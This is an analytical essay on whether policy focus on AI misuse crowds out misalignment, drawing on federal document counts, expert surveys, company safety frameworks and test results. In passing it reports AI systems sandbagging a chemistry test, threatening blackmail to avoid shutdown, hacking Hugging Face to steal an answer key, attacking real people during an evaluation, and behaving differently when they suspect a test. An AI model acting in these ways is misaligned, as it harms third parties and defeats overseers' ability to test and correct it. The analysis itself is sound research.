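# Does attention to AI misuse crowd misalignment out of policy?

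## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two sources of serious harm. Policy writers use "misuse" for cases where people use an AI system to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks, defrauding strangers or developing a biological weapon. They use "misalignment" for cases where an AI system does things that neither its developers nor its users intended. In 2025 and 2026, several AI safety researchers and policy analysts complained that misuse takes up so much of the agenda that misalignment has no rules and no public body in charge of it. Others answer that the two concerns support each other, or that the law already covers misalignment. The disagreement is hard to settle because the complaint combines several claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

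### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sorts the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary and deliberately instructs the system to cause harm that its developer does not want, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper's example is a system that gives its overseers confident answers that stand up to scrutiny, although it in some sense knows they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias instilled by training and harm that the system makes no effort to hide. It separates misuse and misalignment from mistakes, such as an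 agent burning out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and from structural risks, in which many parties interact and no single one is at fault.

Policy writing mostly uses "misuse" and "misalignment" a little more loosely. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend, regardless of what the system knows.

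The DeepMind researchers separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, a developer keeps dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands by training the model to refuse harmful requests, vetting customers and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. To address misalignment, it tries to supervise training better and then treats the finished model as an untrusted insider. But both sets of remedies include monitoring and access controls, which is an early reason to doubt that all spending on one problem comes at the expense of the other.

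Loss of control is the usual policy term for the worst result of misalignment. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, a system might copy itself to servers its developer cannot reach and defeat every attempt to shut it down. For this to happen, the system must be able to undermine control, tend to do so when it has the choice (its propensity), and be deployed in a way that gives it the access and the opportunity.

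Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but neither implies the other. Most misaligned behaviour is small and reversible, and loss of control can have other causes. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could design or instruct a system to escape control, which would be misuse. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add malfunctions unrelated to misaligned aims. Anyone searching policy documents for misalignment therefore has to distinguish it from loss of control. For example, the autonomous systems risk category used by Britain's AI Security Institute covers both misuse escalating out of control and systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Recording that the institute works on "loss of control" would not show which of the two it spends its time on.

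Some events belong under both headings. Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, is told to score well on a test and breaks into another company's servers to get the answers. OpenAI's models did much the same to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026) describes the episode as a break-in at a big online library to steal an answer key. The harm comes from misalignment, because nobody told the agent to attack a third party, but it takes the form of a cyberattack and involves skills a criminal would want. A law that forbids people to hack with AI would not cover this case, whereas one that requires developers to test and contain any model with strong hacking skills would, even if its drafters had only criminals in mind. A law's coverage depends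 on what it requires, so its drafters' fears are a poor guide to what it covers.

### What the proponents say

Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states the complaint most briefly. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno writes that policymakers are "increasingly aware of misuse" and have started to address it, but "are less aware of misalignment". Musheno then describes two laboratory cases. One model, on reading that a high score in a chemistry test would stop its deployment, reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose. Another threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair unless the executive called off its shutdown. Musheno describes these as stress tests, and offers no survey or count to show that policymakers are less aware of misalignment than of misuse.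 Musheno also doesn't blame work on misuse for the gap, and asks policymakers to address both.

A stronger version appeared when Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) interpreted the new remit as limited to harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. That reading is open to challenge because a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. The Center for AI Policy also describes the background to the change in terms of factors other than attention to misuse: rivalry over national power and the partisan associations that the word "safety" had acquired.

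TechTarget's trade press article *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that policymakers often give immediate attention to cybersecurity, misuse and national security but not to fairness, transparency and accountability. It also says it took a cybersecurity scare to produce the US executive order on early government access to advanced models. The safety researchers worry about the same mechanism, but with misalignment as the neglected issue.

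Few figures are available to test this complaint. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, of whom 87% had worked or still worked for the US government. Of the respondents, 72% ranked adversarial misuse among the top three threats, while 39% ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems that high. This fits the complaint, though the second answer is an imperfect proxy for misalignment, since people can also hand over decisions to an obedient machine. The respondents did not think loss of control was remote, either. Their median estimate of the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years was 33%, and they saw no institutional mechanism for acting on a warning sign. A group can evidently take a risk seriously and still rank something else above it.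 As the survey's lead author notes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the summer's loss-of-control incidents came after the survey closed, so its results can serve as a baseline for a repeat.

### Three claims in one

It helps to pull the complaint apart and give each piece a name.

- The attention claim: policymakers give misalignment less attention than misuse.
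- The coverage claim: laws, company frameworks and official definitions leave misalignment out.
- The causal claim: attention to misuse is the reason for either gap. This is crowding out in the strict sense, that attention or resources given to misuse reduce what misalignment would otherwise get.

Counts of documents, hearings and survey answers are evidence about attention, but only a reading of the operative clauses will settle whether policy covers misalignment. Stix and colleagues list California's Senate Bill 53, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and a bipartisan US Senate bill as texts that deal with loss of control by name. A handful of such texts could give misalignment a legal footing even if most officials never thought about it. Attention may well be growing too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes policymakers as "increasingly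 seized" with the subject, though they could still be more seized with misuse. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* rates 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 and gives alignment and control a higher average (1.04) than security and conflict (0.73). These scores are one person's judgements, and a 1 means a bare mention.

### Neglect without crowding out

The attention claim and the coverage claim could both be true without the causal claim being true, because misalignment has difficulties of its own that might keep it off the policy agenda even if nobody had worried about AI and bioweapons. This possibility, independent neglect, is the main alternative to crowding out as an explanation.

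For one thing, many people find the risk speculative. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, because AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others think human extinction is a real possibility. A minister could therefore set the risk aside because it is disputed, even if no fraud with named victims were competing for attention. Loose definitions may add to the doubt. Stix and colleagues warn that if officials declare a loss of control whenever a system misbehaves slightly, they will raise false alarms and sceptics will feel confirmed.

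Measurement is a separate and probably more persistent obstacle. To assess misuse, a tester can set the model a dangerous task and see how far it gets. A regulator can then set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. To assess misalignment, the tester also needs to know what the model tends to do, and models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues say that it remains difficult to assess when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures, so even a legislature willing to regulate misalignment might not know what threshold to set.

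Commercial and government interests may also explain why misalignment loses ground in policy. Leicht argues in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that earlier proposals to control and align AI systems mostly failed because developers wanted to deploy quickly, governments wanted a competitive domestic industry, and armed forces could be expected to want models that do not refuse orders. The agenda Leicht describes as defeated covered criminal misuse as well as escape from human control, so on this account misuse policy failed too. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity. If safety as a whole gets less attention, misalignment loses ground without misuse gaining any.

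None of this refutes the causal claim, which has at least two plausible mechanisms. One is competition for scarce resources, such as a testing institute's staff or a legislature's sitting days. The other is that officials who build their rules around malicious people will ask who the bad actor is in each new risk, a question that has no good answer when the risk is a misaligned system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats humans, human–AI systems or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. That question is also useful for reading statutes, but a text that considers only human adversaries may reflect an older habit rather than attention to AI misuse, because criminal law and military threat assessment assumed human adversaries long before anyone discussed AI misuse.

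Philosophers of AI have a similar-sounding dispute that has little to do with whether attention to misuse crowds misalignment out of policy. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The worry is that a system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one. This trade-off is between properties of AI systems, and it could exist even if governments divided their time evenly between the two risks.

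### What each explanation predicts

The opposite of crowding out is complementarity, the claim that policy against misuse raises, or at least does not lower, attention to misalignment and protection against it. For example, fear of hackers might lead a government to fund testing staff who later discover that a model deceives its overseers. The two concerns can also be part of the same argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* presents malevolent people armed with AI and AI that evades control as two dimensions of a single crisis.

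Crowding out, complementarity and independent neglect imply different outcomes after a misuse shock. A misuse shock is an event that suddenly raises attention to misuse, such as news that a model can exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed.

| What to look at | Crowding out | Complementarity | Independent neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute attention to misalignment after a misuse shock | Falls below its earlier path | Rises, or at least does not fall | Stays on its earlier path |
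| Misalignment's share of all attention to AI risk | Falls | May rise or fall | Falls, because the total has grown |
| Texts that cover misuse | Omit misalignment more often than other texts do | Cover misalignment more often than other texts do | Omit misalignment about as often as other texts do |
| Reasons on record for leaving misalignment out | Misuse has priority; no time or staff to spare | Few omissions to explain | The risk is speculative, hard to test or costly to regulate |
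| Response to a real incident of misalignment | Officials treat it as a problem of hackers and bad actors | Agencies turn their misuse tools on it | Attention rises if doubt was the obstacle, even while concern about misuse stays high |

The row on shares needs care because shares are the easiest figures to produce and the least informative. In an invented year, 100 policy documents each cover one subject: 60 cover misuse, 10 misalignment, and 30 other things. A shock then adds 40 documents on misuse. If the number of misalignment documents stays the same, their share drops from 10% to 7.1% (10 of 140). If four of the ten misalignment authors switch to misuse, the share is 4.3% (6 of 140). If the shock instead leads to two extra documents on misalignment, the share is 8.5% (12 of 142). The share falls in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires the absolute numbers.

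Even absolute numbers can be misleading, because crowding out depends on how much attention misalignment would otherwise have received. That attention could grow every year and still be crowded out, if it would have grown faster without the shock. A before-and-after comparison is therefore better evidence when there is also an earlier trend, or a country that had no shock, to compare with. The kind of attention matters too. An extra paragraph in a strategy paper takes almost no effort to add, so its absence is weak evidence of displacement. It would be strong evidence if a fixed team of evaluators dropped their work on deceptive models to test for bioweapons.

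The test on texts also has a weakness, because long, comprehensive laws tend to mention everything. Misuse and misalignment will often appear together in them just because of their length, so a joint appearance is only modest evidence for complementarity. Drafting history is better evidence. If successive versions of a bill lose clauses on autonomous behaviour as they gain clauses on bioweapons, and the drafters say they cut the first to make room for the second, that is good evidence of crowding out. Complementarity would be well supported if clauses on autonomous behaviour got in because a bill about hackers was already moving.

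## How often policy documents mention misuse and misalignment

US federal documents on AI mention misuse several times as often as misalignment. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checked 684 of them against a list of 24 AI risks. It found that 38 documents (5.6%) mention AI systems pursuing their own goals, while 160 mention fraud. This is good evidence that misuse gets more attention than misalignment in US federal policy, but much weaker evidence that worry about misuse caused the gap. In a smaller comparison of well-known laws, declarations and company policies, misalignment ranks above misuse.

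### The federal count

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. AGORA includes most federal bills, laws and regulations on AI since 2020 and most executive orders. It typically leaves out general laws that affect AI but aren't about it. Hung and colleagues kept documents that federal authorities proposed or issued and whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

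Each document received a score from 1 to 3 on each risk. A 1 means no mention, and a 2 means a brief mention of at most a few sentences, with no specific measures. A 3, which the researchers call good coverage, requires concrete measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more. The text has to address the risk itself, so a general description of how an agency oversees AI does not count.

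According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, to classify the whole archive.

The table gives Hung and colleagues' results for misalignment, three kinds of misuse and two related risks. The last two columns show each count divided by the corresponding count for misalignment.

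| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions | Mentions relative to misalignment | Good coverage relative to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | 38 (5.6%) | 10 | 26% | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 (16.4%) | 48 | 43% | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 (19.0%) | 50 | 38% | 3.4 | 5.0 |
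| Fraud and scams | 160 (23.4%) | 62 | 39% | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 | 33% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 | 27% | 6.9 | 7.1 |

The gap is wider for good coverage than for mentions, because the documents that mention misalignment also tend to say less about it. The difference in depth rests on few cases, though. If five more of the 38 documents had contained a paragraph of concrete measures, misalignment would have matched fraud and disinformation. Hung and colleagues also advise caution about the depth of coverage for rarely mentioned risks.

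Adding up the three misuse rows would count some documents twice, since one document can mention both fraud and cyberattacks. Depending on the overlap, between 160 and 402 documents mention at least one kind of misuse, 4 to 11 times as many as mention misalignment.

### Where the boundaries fall

The row on dangerous capabilities covers both misuse and misalignment. It includes abilities such as deception, hacking and self-proliferation, and its definition covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. A bill requiring tests for such abilities might protect against a misaligned model without describing one. If all 123 of these documents counted towards misalignment, the misalignment total would be between 123 and 161, about the same as for each kind of misuse. Counting them all would be too generous, since many may address only criminal use, but the size of the gap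 clearly depends on whether this category is counted under misuse or misalignment.

The row on robustness is more surprising. More documents mention AI systems that fail or make errors under varying conditions, with no bad actor involved, than mention any kind of misuse. Federal drafters are evidently able to think about harm that nobody intended. This counts against one proposed mechanism for crowding out, namely that officials who are used to looking for a culprit cannot recognise a risk that has none. But they rarely write about systems that work well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

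Other risks are mentioned about as rarely as misalignment. Environmental harm also appears in 38 documents, only two of them with good coverage, and inequality and unemployment appear in 36. If attention to misuse explains why misalignment is mentioned so rarely, it would presumably have to explain these cases too. Hung and colleagues suggest the more general explanation that coverage is thin where harms are technically or politically complex, indirect or cumulative, or where responsibility is unclear. That would be independent neglect, but they offer it as an interpretation and did not test it.

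### How far to trust the numbers

The study's appendix prints the description of cyberattacks and weapons under the heading for fraud, and vice versa. If this is only a printing error, it doesn't affect the counts. If the language model used the swapped descriptions, the 160 documents counted under fraud are about cyberattacks and weapons, and the 112 counted under cyberattacks and weapons are about fraud. This second possibility is worth checking because only 20% of the documents coded as covering fraud mention the finance and insurance sector, which is oddly low for fraud but would be unremarkable for weapons. In either case, fewer documents mention misalignment than either category of misuse.

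Errors by the language model matter more, because they distort small counts most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an online tool built on the same classifications, warns that the model tends to count documents as covering a risk when they only use governance-related language. As an illustration, if the model wrongly flagged one in fifty of the documents that did not mention a given risk, about 13 of the 38 misalignment documents would be false alarms, compared with about 12 of the 112 on cyberattacks and weapons. The true ratio of cyberattack and weapons documents to misalignment documents would then be about 4 instead of 2.9. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the patterns indicative on its project page and says that a systematic validation study is still under way.

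The study also gives proposed and enacted texts equal weight, so a bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order. Some of the documents are too narrow to be expected to discuss misalignment or fraud. One is a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research topic. Texts like this lower every percentage in the table, so the ratios between risks are more informative than the percentages themselves.

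AGORA focuses on texts about AI, so it will miss much of the ordinary criminal law on fraud and hacking, which applies whether or not the offender used AI. The count therefore probably understates how well the law covers misuse. It may also understate coverage of misalignment wherever general rules on liability or product safety apply.

### Why a second count points the other way

Unlike the other counts, Covi Franklin's *Most AI governance doesn't govern* ranks misalignment above misuse. It gives policy instruments an average score of 1.04 out of 3 for alignment and control and 0.73 for security and conflict. Alignment and control scores highest of Franklin's eight risk categories, but even there a typical instrument does little more than acknowledge the risk. A score of 2 requires specific provisions, and a 3 also requires audits, penalties or an oversight body to back them.

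The conflict comes mainly from the choice of documents. Franklin chose documents for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI, including the EU AI Act, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. People who write such documents have advanced models in mind. AGORA includes any federal document that deals substantively with AI, such as an act on training procurement staff.

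Alignment and control still ranks above security and conflict when the company frameworks are excluded. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each score 2.3 in both categories, so removing them lowers alignment and control to about 0.91 and security and conflict to about 0.56. The EU AI Act on its own also scores higher for alignment (1.3) than for security (0.5).

Franklin's categories also differ from the MIT list, and none is specifically for misuse. The security and conflict category presumably contains much of it, but disinformation seems to belong under information and epistemic risks, which average 0.62. The alignment and control category doesn't measure misalignment alone. Franklin attributes its high score to tools that AI companies already use, such as safety evaluations, adversarial testing and disclosure, which also help against misuse. Monitoring for deceptive alignment,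 in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims, is one of eleven specific risks with scores near zero across all 21 instruments. A document can therefore score well on alignment and control while hardly addressing the kind of misalignment that most worries safety researchers.

Franklin's scores are public, along with the excerpts and reasoning behind them, so others can dispute them. But with 21 instruments and one scorer, a few different judgements would noticeably change an average.

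The two results are compatible. US federal texts on AI rarely mention misalignment, while the small set of instruments aimed at frontier models mentions it fairly often, though without much depth. The federal texts are closer to what a legislator reads every day, but protection against a misaligned frontier model would have to come mostly from the frontier instruments. Only 2% of Franklin's pairings of those instruments with risk categories reach the level of provisions with enforcement.

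### What experts and companies put first

An imbalance in documents would be easier to defend if experts considered misalignment a minor risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their views after seeing how the others answered.

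Misalignment was not among the five risks rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing at the expense of safety), cyberattacks and weapons, concentration of power, and false information. Their averages were between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. Misalignment was also missing from the top five when each expert named up to three main concerns. Cyberattacks and weapons led that list with 26.8%.

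Misalignment ranks higher in the experts' estimates of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They put the chance that it would cause such harm by 2030 at 9% if governments and organisations took pragmatic measures, 8 percentage points lower than without new measures. That implies a chance of about 17% without new measures, compared with 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. On these estimates, misalignment carries about four-fifths of the catastrophic risk of cyberattacks and weapons but gets about a third as many mentions in federal documents.

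The ranking gives moderate support to the view that federal documents mention misalignment less than expert concern would warrant. But the number of documents that mention a risk need not be proportional to its danger, since some risks need only one good law, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks policy could reduce most cheaply. Their experts chose which risks they were competent to judge, and may well worry more about those risks than other specialists would. The experts also disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record. Some thought current systems could not have goals of their own, while others thought deception was already well demonstrated.

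The gap is even wider in business. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by the same research team, examined the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies. It found that 35% acknowledged AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks as a risk, 29% acknowledged fraud, and 2% acknowledged misalignment. Only two of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI mentioned misalignment. An annual report has room for both risks, so attention to misuse is unlikely to have displaced misalignment. More probably, companies write about the dangers they expect to face, and most expect fraud and hacking. If relevance alone can produce such a lopsided pattern in company reports, a lopsided pattern in federal documents is not in itself a sign of crowding out.

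### Is attention zero-sum?

The theoretical case for crowding out comes from research on agenda-setting, the study of how issues gain and lose public attention. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) argued that problems compete for a place in public arenas such as newspapers, legislatures and courts. Every arena has a carrying capacity, because column inches, hearing days and staff are limited. The attention a problem gets therefore depends on its competitors as well as on the harm it does. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) developed this idea into an explicit zero-sum theory, in which one issue gains attention at the expense of others, and applied it to American public opinion on the Gulf War, the recession and the budget deficit.

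Even if a legislature's total attention is fixed, as the theory holds, a surge of interest in AI-enabled hacking could take attention from farm policy rather than from misalignment. Legislators might even treat misuse and misalignment as a single issue, "AI risk", which gets more attention when either makes news. Misuse crowds out misalignment only if the two compete with each other, for instance because one committee or one testing team handles both. Capacity can also grow, since an alarmed government may hire more staff.

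The choice of measure partly determines how zero-sum attention looks. In the Delphi study, a small-scale example, experts could rate every risk as severe but could name only three main concerns, so choosing one risk left fewer places for the others. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity and 8th among main concerns.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the reverse claim, made by critics, that talk of AI destroying humanity diverts attention from harms that are already happening, such as bias. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about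 catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, and people remained more concerned about the immediate harms.

This is the best experimental evidence available on whether one AI risk displaces another, and it favours complementarity or at least independence. It applies only partly to policy. The participants were members of the public, who can worry about a second danger without neglecting the first, whereas a committee that schedules a hearing on fraud has less time for other risks. The researchers measured the effect of a few headlines, but policy agendas shift over months of news. They also tested whether speculative risks distract from familiar ones, which is the reverse of the question here. Concern about familiar harms was already strong and may be hard to dislodge. Concern about misalignment is weaker, and a vivid story about hackers might displace it more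 easily. An experiment that showed legislative staff news of AI-enabled crime, and then asked them to divide a fixed budget between risks, would address the question much more directly.

### What a test over time would need

The federal count cannot show whether attention to misuse crowds out misalignment, because it combines six years into one total. The total of 38 documents could reflect a steady rise, a flat line, or a peak followed by a collapse after a scare about misuse. Hung and colleagues also do not report how often misuse and misalignment appear in the same document. If the two were unrelated, about six documents (38 × 112 ÷ 684) would mention misalignment as well as cyberattacks and weapons by chance. A much lower number would suggest crowding out, and a much higher one would suggest that attention to one risk encourages attention to the other, although long documents that cover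 many risks would also raise the number.

A proper test would follow both subjects month by month. In its simplest form, with M for attention to misalignment, U for attention to misuse and X for everything else that drives interest in AI, a researcher would estimate

M(t) = a + b·M(t−1) + c·U(t−1) + d·X(t) + error

A negative c means that misalignment loses attention in the month after misuse gains it, which is crowding out. A positive c suggests complementarity, and a c near zero suggests independent neglect. M and U must be absolute amounts, not shares.

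The release of a powerful new model raises interest in both misuse and misalignment, so a researcher who failed to account for such releases would wrongly conclude that attention to one risk increases attention to the other. One solution is to study only events that concern misuse alone, such as a large fraud with cloned voices, and to compare the affected legislature's attention to misalignment in the months that follow with that of a legislature elsewhere that had no such case. A risk unrelated to the event or the response to it, such as AI's environmental impact, could serve as a second comparison. If it loses as much attention as misalignment does, the cause is a crowded agenda in general.

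Federal documents alone are too few for this analysis. Thirty-eight appeared in six years, or about three every half-year. At that rate, about one half-year in 25 would have none by chance, and a shock that halved the rate would be practically impossible to detect. Researchers would need a finer measure, preferably of something in limited supply, such as minutes spent in committee hearings or the working hours of government testing teams.

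## How company safety frameworks set thresholds for misuse and misalignment

Companies that develop frontier models publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they add when a model has them. For misuse, the frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds in areas such as biology and hacking. Misalignment rarely has a threshold of its own. Instead, companies either argue in writing that the risk is low or tie their safeguards to an ability that is easier to measure. The versions published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this difference comes more from the difficulty of measuring misalignment than from a preoccupation with misuse.

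### Building a misuse threshold

The lower of the two biological thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), called High, shows how a company builds one.

1. Name an actor and a harm. The actor is a novice with a basic technical background, and the harm is the creation of a known biological or chemical threat.
2. Choose a baseline, meaning what the same person could do without the model. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use.
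3. Measure uplift, the ability that the model adds to that baseline.
4. Set a level. For OpenAI it is "meaningful" help.
5. Attach safeguards. A model at the High level needs adequate protections before release. At the next level, Critical, it needs them during development too.

In its simplest form, uplift is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with baseline tools only)

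Suppose that 5 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 15 of 50 complete it with the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. If the comparison group may instead use last year's model, each new model will seem to add only a little, even as the total uplift grows. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, avoids this problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) criticise several companies for a related practice, measuring risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

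Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are an example of this measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. At eight hours per working day, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times as fast. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

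Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have met it. The figures are also less objective than a success rate, because they rely on graders' estimates and participants' opinions of what they could have done alone. Setting the level therefore involves a lot of judgement, even for misuse. Stelling and colleagues found the same across the industry. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

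Cyber thresholds can be defined without reference to a human attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company rates Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This definition doesn't mention novices or compare the model with a search engine. A model that meets it would be as dangerous attacking on its own initiative as in a criminal's hands, and OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover cyber abuse as well as alignment and monitoring. Hacking ability can also be measured well enough that a US executive order of June 2026 relies on a benchmark of it.

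### Applying the same steps to misalignment

Misalignment has no outside actor to name. A company that worries about misuse can take the supply of malicious people for granted, so it only needs to know what its model would add to their abilities. If the model itself is the possible adversary, the company must also estimate how often it would try. Roughly,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

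Capability tests help estimate the second and third terms. The first term depends on the model's propensity in the case of misalignment, but for misuse it comes from crime statistics and intelligence about terrorists, which exist independently of the model.

The harm from misalignment is also harder to specify. A bioweapon is one outcome with a fairly well-known series of steps, whereas a misaligned model might steal data, disable monitoring or quietly do poor work on safety research. There is no agreed baseline either. A company could compare the model with its predecessor, with a human employee who has the same access, or with a standard of no unauthorised actions at all, and these give very different answers. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in one task out of 10,000. That may be better than the average employee, but if copies of the agent perform a million tasks a day, they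 will take about 100 unauthorised actions daily.

Misuse and misalignment also call for safeguards at different times. Unless they steal its weights, outsiders can misuse a model only after its release, so a check before release makes sense. A misaligned model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of internal development and testing grow with capability.

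Anthropic's answer to these difficulties is a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings. It defends a series of claims about the company's models, including these:

- They are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Severe misalignment that is pervasive and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely.
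- If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

This resembles a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues write that such a case can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that controls would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Anthropic makes all three arguments. Because it has only moderate confidence in its controls against pervasive misalignment, it relies heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. That claim is based partly on tests of how the models behave, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

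### When a model suspects a test

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates two properties. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same way regardless. A model that always recognised tests but never changed its behaviour would cause testers no trouble.

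Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting differently.

Some arithmetic shows why testers worry anyway. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. The rate of bad behaviour that the tester observes is

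observed rate = w × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − w) × (rate when unsuspecting)

If a tester sees no bad actions in 1,000 runs, and every run is informative about ordinary use, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and suspicion might have improved its behaviour, only the other 40 are informative, and the tester can rule out only rates above roughly 7%. Those 40 are also unlikely to be typical, because they probably include the simplest scenarios or the most realistic ones.

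Anthropic's own measure is stricter than AISI's. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored each one. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

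A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seemed to think nothing was real.

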